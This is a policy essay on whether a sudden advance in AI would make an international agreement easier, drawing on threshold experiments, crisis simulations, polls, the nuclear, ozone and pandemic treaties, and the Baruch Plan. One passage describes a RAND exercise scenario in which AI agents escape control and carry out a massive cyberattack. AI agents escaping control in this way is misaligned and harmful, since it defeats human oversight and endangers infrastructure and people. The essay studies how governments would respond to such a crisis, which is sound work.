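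This is a serious problem for the view that a sudden advance in AI would make agreement easier. After a startling advance, every government could accept that AI might cause a catastrophe but still have no idea how capable a model would have to be to cause one. Each could then persuade itself that one more training run would probably be safe.

By the same calculation, the limit would double to about 31.6 chips if the players stood to lose €30 rather than €15, so people who expect a worse catastrophe should be able to cooperate even when the threshold is less certain. But a surprising AI model might increase uncertainty as well as fear, since it would show that experts had misjudged how fast the technology was moving.

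The limit of 15.8 depends on the prices in the game and is not specific to AI. But the dangerous level of AI capability is very unlikely to be known with nearly the precision that the students needed. Neither of the compute thresholds in European and American law marks a known point at which models become catastrophic, and nobody can even give reliable odds for where that point might be. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that in some experiments groups did worse when they didn't know the odds than when they did, and in others there was no significant difference.

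People seem to cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to evidence cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025). Scientists could therefore encourage cooperation by persuading governments that a dangerous level exists, even before anyone can locate it.

### Warnings that arrive halfway through

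Governments would learn of a capability jump after they had already formed policies and habits. The experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues comes closer to this situation because some groups received an unexpected warning midway through the game. The researchers put 240 people from an Australian university into groups of six and gave each player $40. The rules resembled Milinski's, except that a group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money.

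Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay somewhere between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups learned that the range had narrowed to between $84 and $156, and others that it had narrowed to between $108 and $132. The researchers then counted how many of the ten groups in each version had paid at least $120:

| What players knew | Groups that paid at least $120 |
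|---|---|
| Exact threshold from the start | 9 of 10 |
| Wide range throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Wide range, then a vague warning | 4 of 10 |
| Wide range, then a precise warning | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The increase from three successful groups to seven was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few groups. Payments peaked in the round after the warning and then tended to fall. Only two of the groups that received the precise warning paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, although this was just $22 per player.

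In that experiment, players learned more from the warning about a danger whose expected location had not changed. A jump in AI would more likely suggest that the danger was closer than people had thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested a warning of this second kind with 750 online players in groups of five. The groups began with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some learned that it now lay between 135 and 165, and others that it lay between 145 and 155.

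Players responded by contributing much more, but only 28% of groups with the less precise warning and 36% of those with the more precise one reached 150 tokens. The figure was also 28% among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 tokens from the start, so the warnings made no significant difference to success at that level. Knowing the threshold helps less when reaching it requires larger contributions. Even when players knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens, only 64% of groups got there.

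Part of the problem was that the warning came late. Five players could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had contributed 50 by the halfway point needed the maximum from every player in every remaining round. Governments could face a similar limit if a jump in AI leaves only a year or two before more dangerous models arrive. Even with an unprecedented effort, they may not have inspectors or secure data centres ready in time.

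The players' latest pledges also predicted their payments much better than their initial pledges did. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a precise climate warning should oblige countries to submit new commitments. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring members to convene and revise their commitments whenever a model passes an agreed test.

Discussion among players can also help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when members could express how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures, but its abstract says that genuine free riders were "unfazed". The willing members of a large group may be able to make up for a few free riders, but this would be harder in an agreement between Washington and Beijing, where one free rider would be half the group.

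The players in these games are students and online volunteers playing for small sums, so the results may not apply to states. The players have no voters, generals or companies to satisfy, they take the experimenter's word that the threshold exists, and they suffer no serious harm if they fail. They also cannot sign an enforceable treaty or punish cheats. Barrett and Dannenberg think such penalties are necessary when a threshold is very uncertain, so the games may make cooperation look harder in this respect than it is for governments.

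In another respect, the games probably make cooperation easier than it would be between states developing AI. A player who refuses to pay saves a few euros but gains no power over the others, whereas a state that raced ahead in AI might. The experiments are best read as evidence that fear alone often fails to produce cooperation, even when there is no prize for winning.

### Officials and experts in simulated crises

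Crisis exercises include the prize that the laboratory games leave out. A designer writes a scenario, and officials or experts play the people who would have to respond. The research organisation RAND ran nine scenarios about AGI crises a total of 52 times within about a year, according to RAND's Girven.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the most relevant scenario, Two Moonshots, which had been run six times. The players advise the US President. They first learn from US intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

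Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Players who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Players' positions also depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Those who did were more inclined to risk a crisis with China, and wanted to act so aggressively that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

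All of these people had received the same news, but their recommendations depended on how they weighed the danger against the prize, as one would expect from the adhere-or-race game. This is some of the best available evidence against the idea that a sufficiently dramatic advance would lead everyone to the same conclusion. It also suggests that the response depends heavily on who is in office at the time and what their advisers have already told them about first-mover advantages.

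*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which the disaster has already begun. Players again played the top level of the US National Security Council. A massive cyberattack hits the country, and nobody knows who is behind it. About a week later in the story, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped control and are spreading through the world's networks.

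The players preferred widely different and often incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. So during that first week, an event that should give Washington and Beijing a common enemy could look like an attack by one on the other. If either government retaliated then, it would damage the relationship it needed afterwards. Joint procedures for working out who or what caused an attack would help, and governments could agree on them without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

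European officials had similar trouble deciding what they were facing. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without an agreed definition of a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they were in one.

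Because FlowGPT's developer was a national champion, restraining it meant admitting a mistake and accepting political and economic damage. The officials also could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. A safety standard requiring outside testing and incident reports would have given them some of the information they lacked, but the crisis was a poor time to start writing one. The participants thought that international cooperation was necessary but that negotiations during the crisis were too slow, so they wanted frameworks that governments could activate quickly.

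Some of the officials' discussion also supported the hopeful view. They saw that the crisis brought attention, money and political will, and discussed how to use these to make lasting preparations. Some also considered sharing intelligence about the threat with potential adversaries, while others preferred to keep it within small groups of trusted allies.

None of this evidence shows how often governments cooperate. RAND uses its exercises mainly to find out what officials would want to know and have ready, and Smith and colleagues say that judging the best policies will take more runs of each scenario. The designers also decide much of the outcome in advance. For example, the second half of the European exercise introduced a rival model with equal abilities, few safeguards and openly available weights, so officials could no longer control the danger by putting pressure on one company, as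 they had just been discussing.

The larger gap is that nobody represented China in either American scenario. Every player was on the American side, so a group that favoured an understanding with Beijing could recommend an offer but could not find out whether Beijing would accept. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about an AI race, players do represent China, as well as the United States and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had overseen 43 of these games concluded that racing was destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their conclusions describe patterns they had noticed, and an expert who plays China can only guess what its leaders would sign.

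For *Red Kraken*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, invited members of two US House of Representatives committees to play the American government and used an AI agent to play Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may give network defenders good practice, but a record of past attacks contains little about what would persuade the Chinese government to accept inspections.

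### Public concern and what people would give up

Opinion polls, unlike the exercises, allow a comparison of the same country before and after a real AI release. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and 52% in August 2023.

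Concern did not visibly change immediately after the release, but it rose over the following eight months. In that time, millions of people tried the technology, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, and well-known researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. The poll cannot separate these influences. This evidence suggests that a negotiator who expected the public to demand action within days of a sudden advance in AI would have been disappointed and might have given up too early.

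Concern also lasted longer than the issue-attention cycle would suggest, standing at 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Between those polls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed American investors and politicians because it came close to the best American systems. An advance can evidently matter a great deal to governments without making the public more worried.

Pew's question measures the salience of AI only indirectly, because it covers everything from lost jobs to fake videos and because someone can be concerned about AI while caring far more about the price of food. There seems to be no comparable survey series that measures support for an international AI agreement, using the same wording before and after a major release.

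People in different countries also start from very different views. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* cites Ipsos polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of Dutch people. Chinese respondents to online polls tend to be more urban and educated than the population as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. Since 2022, the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks had risen by ten points in Germany and France and by four in the United States. Over roughly the same period, more Americans became worried about AI and slightly more came to see it as useful, which raises both the danger and the benefit that a government perceives in it.

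*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) compared August 2026 surveys of Anthropic's staff and of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Anthropic's employees know more about the next models than most people do, but they also have reasons to believe in their company's product, so the gap does not prove the public wrong.

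The gap complicates the case for waiting. A capability jump shows people what a model can do today, but the public and insiders apparently already agree about that. Rules for frontier models mostly concern the next models. If the public sees each advance as a remarkable product and not as a sign of what will follow, even a large jump could leave most people unconvinced that governments need to act before the next one.

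Support for AI regulation in general is broad. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including the United States, China and much of Europe, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, and 70% thought that AI regulation was necessary. Respondents could easily agree because they were not asked to weigh regulation against any drawbacks.

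Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, did ask about a trade-off. They asked 2,000 American adults in 2018 whether the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. They mentioned common safety standards as one form of cooperation. They also asked whether the country should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse.

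On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many people evidently did not feel they had to choose. After a jump, politicians could therefore find some public support for either an agreement or a race, and might be tempted to promise both.

The survey also tested whether framing AI development as a race affected people's answers. Before answering, some respondents read an argument for staying ahead of China, some a warning about the dangers of an arms race, and some an appeal to common humanity. The warning reduced support for military investment. The messages otherwise had little effect, and the nationalist argument did not noticeably reduce support for cooperation. Attitudes may have hardened since 2018, when few people had used a chatbot and AI was a smaller part of the rivalry with China.

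The experiment varied the arguments for cooperation but not its terms. Respondents never learned whether China had already accepted the standard, or whether inspectors could catch it cheating. Those facts should matter most to someone who would hold back only if the other side did too.

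## Agreements after disasters and discoveries: nuclear power, the ozone layer and pandemics

Governments that sign a treaty after an alarming event take on real duties, whereas students in a game and people answering a survey risk very little. The governments' record is mixed, and the severity of an event is evidently a poor guide to what they will agree to afterwards. The Chernobyl disaster led to two binding agreements within five months. COVID-19, which killed far more people, led to an agreement that no country could yet sign in late 2026.

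### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. After a presidential commission investigated, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to inspect one another's plants.

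No treaty followed. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports that the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention on safety cooperation and emergency assistance. They took the proposal to the IAEA, a UN-affiliated body, where the prevailing view was that a binding text would take too long and that the agency should first write advisory guidelines, which negotiators could use later. The IAEA issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

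On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout and Swedish officials had asked Moscow about it. No treaty required the Soviet government to warn its neighbours. IAEA members negotiated two conventions in four months, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on assistance. The agency's General Conference adopted both at a special session on 24–26 September, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The notification convention took effect a month later.

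The treaty came five months after the Chernobyl explosion, but the work behind it had started earlier, with guidelines written after Three Mile Island that covered the same subjects. An attempt in the 1960s to draft an assistance agreement had failed. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that a shock can turn an existing text into law, but much weaker evidence that a shock can get a text written.

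In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Like Chernobyl, the accident received the highest rating on the international scale. This time IAEA members adopted a non-binding action plan. One of its 12 areas dealt with law, which IAEA lawyers say mainly emphasized putting existing treaties into effect. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment requiring countries to design new plants to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding area. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 a diplomatic conference adopted the aim in a non-binding declaration instead.

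Several differences between the accidents help explain these outcomes. Chernobyl contaminated food and farmland in countries that had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors. Three Mile Island caused no comparable contamination, and much of Fukushima's fallout drifted over the Pacific. In April 2011, Diplomatic Courier cited a Japanese estimate that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radiation as Chernobyl. Chernobyl also exposed an obvious gap in international law, which the 1986 conventions had filled by the time of Fukushima.

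The IAEA helps to explain why treaties followed one of the three accidents so quickly. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency employed both nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers. Without it, Cold War governments would first have had to agree on where to meet and whose experts to believe. The agency cannot explain why the other two accidents led to no treaties, because it existed at the time of all three.

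The nuclear industry also stood to gain from new agreements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA describe an effort after Chernobyl to restore public and political confidence in nuclear energy, so countries that relied on reactors signed partly to protect their nuclear power programmes. The developer of a startling AI model would have much less reason to seek new rules, because the same event that frightened people would also advertise its product.

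### What the nuclear safety treaties require

The notification convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government must then tell the countries at risk what happened, when and exactly where, directly or through the IAEA (IAEA, 2022). Three Mile Island would probably not have met this test. The American state laws on AI incidents have a similar weakness in their injury condition.

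The assistance convention is milder still. A government that receives a request for help must promptly say whether it can provide any, and on what terms, but it may refuse.

Rules on how to run a reactor took much longer. Governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It covers civil power plants on land and consists of general principles, such as keeping the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Article 6 comes closest to a halting condition, requiring each government to review its existing plants, urgently make reasonably practicable improvements, and plan to shut down any plant that it cannot bring up to standard. However, the government itself judges whether a plant can meet the standard, and it may consider its energy needs and the economic cost when choosing the shutdown date.

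The main check under the Convention on Nuclear Safety is peer review. Every three years, each party submits a report on how it is meeting its obligations. The other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss it at a meeting in Vienna. An official who has neglected a problem may be embarrassed there, but the convention provides for no fines and gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a plant.

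The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers: fundamental principles, requirements, and guides on how to meet the requirements. The agency must follow them in its own operations, but governments can choose whether to write them into national regulations. Since 1982 the agency has sent teams to review the operation of individual plants, but only when a government invites them. Its rules on transporting radioactive material have more force, because the UN agencies for shipping and aviation base their own regulations on them. An AI testing standard could gain force in the same way if regulators adopted it.

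Nuclear operators carry out some of the strictest inspections themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced staff from other companies to examine a plant, rates its performance, and shows chief executives how they compare with their peers. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. The companies accepted this because Three Mile Island had shown that one operator's accident could damage them all. After Chernobyl, operators from East and West set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to do similar reviews internationally. WANO keeps its findings confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from judging the results.

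AI companies might also see that a rival's disaster would hurt them, and insurers could reward good ratings. But American power companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI companies compete directly, and an inspector from a rival would learn trade secrets.

The notification duty, the safety convention's reporting requirement and the IAEA's standards carry no penalties for countries that ignore them. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and their measurements pointed to a source in the southern Urals. Russia denied that its facilities were responsible and faced no further consequences. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so it isn't clear that Russia had a duty to report the release. Still, the stations detected it without Russia's help. The theft of an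 AI model's weights would leave nothing in the air for such stations to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists AI's digital and hard-to-detect nature among the common objections to nuclear comparisons.

### The ozone layer

The first ozone treaty came before scientists announced the ozone hole, though people often describe the ozone treaties as a response to it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries soon restricted CFC sprays, and in the early 1980s the UN Environment Programme began organising treaty talks.

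The talks stalled over limits, with each side proposing a rule that would require little change from it. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which most of them had already largely banned at home. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like the one it already had, which left its factories room to increase output. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits. It committed governments to cooperate on research and exchange information, and provided a procedure for adding protocols.

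In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted so large a loss. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after the paper appeared, and agreed to freeze and then halve their consumption of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

It is hard to say how much the Antarctic ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. The hole raised public concern, but it probably did more to tighten the limits on CFCs later than to create them. Governments had already planned to negotiate a protocol when they adopted the Vienna Convention, and scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole in September 1987. The decisive evidence against CFCs came from research flights over Antarctica that were still under way as the talks ended that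 month.

Substitutes for CFCs were also not ready when DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The company had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and in 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years if rules created a market for them. So DuPont expected to have another product to sell, and the treaty made that product worth developing. A developer of frontier models has no comparable product to switch to if a halting condition takes its model off the market.

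The protocol would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no government had to limit its industry while most others carried on. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained them. In an assurance game, the ratification rule makes each state more confident that others will adhere, and the trade ban reduces what a state gains by staying out. Developing countries received an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

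The limits then became much stricter. Members can speed up the cuts for substances already on the list without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The world has since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances, measured against 1990 levels. AI rules could use a similar procedure, because any threshold based on training compute will soon be out of date. But a country that led in AI might well refuse to let its rivals vote on tighter limits for its companies.

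The ozone case was also unusually easy because the limits appeared to serve the United States' own interests. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of well over $1 trillion over the following century and more, even if the United States acted alone. In the adhere-or-race game, this means adhering was the best choice for the United States whatever the others did. The Montreal Protocol is a good model for designing an agreement, but it is little evidence that governments will give up something they badly want.

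### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

Earlier outbreaks had produced modest changes. After SARS in 2003, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks. After Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, experts called for better coordination, but no new treaty followed.

WHO members took almost two years from the declaration of the COVID-19 emergency to set up a negotiating body, even though the pandemic seemed to have everything a treaty might need: worldwide harm, years of attention and an established international organisation. The negotiators missed their deadline of May 2024 and reached agreement on 16 April 2025, according to the text that the WHO (2025) sent to its Assembly. In May, an Assembly committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health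 Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

That vote was possible because governments had postponed the most contentious part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) is right that the treaty is in limbo, but it has not yet been signed.

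In NPR's account of the dispute, poorer countries remember waiting for vaccines while rich ones bought several times what they needed. They want guarantees that if they share a virus sample or its genetic sequence, they will receive the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO. But they object to making researchers accept conditions before using the data, because they think this would slow science down. One compromise would attach the conditions to the sale of products instead. Critics say poorer countries would lose their leverage once companies had the data.

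The Assembly extended the talks in May 2026 because the annex was unfinished, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. In September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects was concerned about further delay. By mid-November, negotiators had held nine rounds without agreement, but News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quoted them as saying they had made considerable progress, and three more rounds were planned. Members reaffirmed a target of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they meet that target, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after the emergency began.

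The United States has left the WHO and takes no part in the talks. It is making its own deals, which exchange health aid for pathogen data and could weaken the common system. The finished agreement would not bind its members very tightly. Its implementation body must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations, and the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. A member can leave with a year's notice after its first two years.

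Revising an existing agreement was quicker. Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, 2025). The regulations bind every member that does not opt out in time, so dozens of parliaments did not have to ratify the changes first. However, the United States rejected the amendments. An AI treaty with a simple amendment procedure might be worth having before a crisis, even if its first version did very little.

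The governments still arguing over the annex agree that pandemics are dangerous but disagree about who should receive the benefits of cooperation. Fearon expects this kind of bargaining to slow as the stakes rise. A duty to report AI incidents would mostly avoid this problem. But if an agreement asked countries without frontier models to give up developing them, those countries would almost certainly demand access to others' models in return, and the talks could resemble those over vaccines.

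### Do five conditions explain the pattern?

Writers drawing lessons for AI from these cases have proposed five conditions that help an alarming event lead to an international agreement: an existing institution that can convene governments, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, politics that favour cooperation, and a ready solution. The table applies these conditions to the five events, though some entries are debatable.

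| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after the protocol | Origin disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Expected | Yes |
| Favourable politics | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ready solution | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
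| Binding result | None | Two conventions in 5 months | None | Protocol in 28 months | Adopted after 5 years; not in force |

The conditions are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. A suitable institution existed in all five cases, so the comparison cannot show what happens without one. The Montreal Protocol was agreed before scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole, although they had good reasons to think that CFCs destroyed ozone in general.

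"Favourable politics" is the hardest condition to apply in advance. In April 1986, few people would have expected the Soviet Union to be a promising partner for a treaty on openness about accidents. Calling the politics favourable because governments signed doesn't explain why they signed. The condition would be more useful if it specified something observable beforehand, such as whether the government responsible for the hazard had already asked for common rules.

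Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and five events cover at most five of them, so many other rules would fit the events equally well. For example, a rule requiring only harm across borders and an at least partly ready solution would also separate Chernobyl and the ozone hole from the other three. The good fit is not an independent test of the conditions, because people derived them from much the same cases.

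The choice of cases also matters. These events are well documented and often come up in discussions of AI, partly because some of them led to famous treaties. Other disasters led to slow agreements or none. In 1957, a fire at the Windscale reactor in England sent radioactive material over continental Europe, and no notification treaty followed. In 1997, smoke from Indonesian forest fires covered much of Southeast Asia. The source was clear and a regional organisation already existed, but its members took until 2002 to sign an agreement on haze, and Indonesia did not ratify it until 2014.

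No large statistical study seems to have tested the five conditions against a full list of crises, including those that led to no agreement. The closest evidence concerns domestic policy. Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries over eight years and found that more frequent or more severe natural disasters were generally not associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. This gives some reason to doubt that severity alone is enough to produce an agreement, but the comparison is limited because floods and earthquakes are familiar hazards, and a country can prepare for them without a rival's consent.

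Comparing the agreements that followed Chernobyl with each other is more informative than comparing events as different as a reactor accident, ozone loss and a pandemic. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed on duties to notify and assist each other, but they took eight years to agree on a convention on reactor safety. Both efforts went through the same institution and responded to the same accident, which had a clear cause. The faster agreements built on an existing draft and required much less of governments. If AI follows this pattern, governments could accept a duty to warn each other fairly quickly after a sudden advance, but would take years to agree on common limits on developing models.

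### A capability jump that harms nobody

The first section described an AI model that finds thousands of software flaws but that nobody has used in an attack. Such a model would not at first have caused any cross-border harm. The ozone hole suggests that governments can act on harm they expect, but they had a fairly specific account of how CFCs would cause that harm, and no country could use the hole against another.

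The cause of a sudden advance in AI would be clear only in the limited sense that everyone would know which company had built the model. People would be much less sure what to expect from the next model, and would probably interpret the advance according to what they already believed. After Chernobyl, by contrast, people disagreed about how many would eventually die, but almost everyone agreed that the explosion was bad.

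An agreement would also be harder politically after a sudden advance in AI than after an accident. The Soviet Union gained nothing from the damaged reactor, whereas the country with the new model would have something its rivals wanted. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which by 1986 had near-universal membership, its own technical staff and experience of drafting treaties. Negotiators could take some wording from existing safety laws and codes, but these differ on when a developer must stop.

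Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, argues that the comparison is still useful because such differences can show which nuclear policies would not transfer. The notification convention, for example, requires governments to tell others promptly what has happened, which would suit a capability jump well. But that duty begins with a release that may harm another country, and an AI version would have to begin earlier, when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous.

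## Agreements after new weapons: the nuclear record since 1945

A sudden advance in AI would be more like a weapons test than a reactor accident, because it would show that the technology works rather than that it can fail. The atomic bomb is the strongest evidence against expecting such a demonstration to bring agreement. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, no government could doubt the bomb's power, and within a year the Americans had offered to hand the technology to an international body. The talks failed, and a nuclear arms race followed.

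### Disarmament first or inspection first

The offer grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), a study for the US State Department usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two officials who led the work. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. They thought a promise to renounce bombs would be too weak, even with inspections, because the same uranium and many of the same plants could serve both reactors and bombs. The Authority would therefore own the uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any dangerous plant in national hands would then be an obvious violation, whatever its stated purpose.

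Individual countries could still run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that such denaturing isn't technically possible.

Under the plan, the United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and materials in stages, ending with its bombs. The officials who forwarded the report stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. They also saw a risk in explaining the plan, because they estimated that the information other governments would need to judge it could take up to a year off a capable country's five-year effort to build a bomb.

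President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), delivered on 14 June 1946, he said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a system of control was working and penalties were in place. Under the plan, the five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over punishing violators. The Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, as one of its earliest tasks.

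The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws, international controls would come later, and the veto would remain.

Goldschmidt, who was a scientific adviser to the French delegation at the talks, explains in *A forerunner of the NPT?* why the order mattered so much. The United States was reducing its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on the secrecy of its factories and military sites to protect it from an American atomic attack. Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first.

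The Americans would have kept their bombs and gained a list of targets if they had quit after the uranium survey, while a Soviet exit after American disarmament would have left the Soviets with their secrecy and no bombs to face. Both governments could have preferred a working agreement to an arms race and still refused to go first. The adhere-or-race game leaves this problem out because the two states move at the same time.

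At the end of December 1946, the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the vote from having any effect.

The Soviet Union offered more in June 1947, when it proposed an international commission whose own inspectors would periodically visit mines and nuclear plants in every member country. Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues the next day that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But the Soviets still wanted the bombs destroyed before inspections began, and the Western majority rejected the proposal in April 1948.

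Goldschmidt helped draft the rejection, which said it was unrealistic to expect any country to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that no other country could make them. By 1986, 127 countries had done roughly that by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Goldschmidt later wondered whether the West had missed a unique chance, though not a chance to persuade either power to give up the bomb in 1948. The Soviet leadership may have made the offer only because it was sure the offer would be refused.

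### The bomb produced a proposal and a race

In August 1945, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from his archive. In October 1946, a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the country appeared to oppose any kind of verification. The next month, Stalin agreed to add international inspection to the Soviet position. The cables show that he followed the talks carefully, but not that he wanted them to succeed. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb project. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to be free of outside control.

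American support was shallow too. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, and many officials expected a long monopoly, which gave them little reason to trade away their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but they took four. Scientists who thought Groves was wrong could not argue the point properly because secrecy rules kept them from the relevant information.

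Intense public attention to the bomb did not consistently increase support for international control. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought that other countries would soon build one anyway. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies reduced support for international control among both the public and officials.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it, and that success would have required something as drastic as a more accommodating Soviet leader, or two powers equal in both nuclear and conventional strength.

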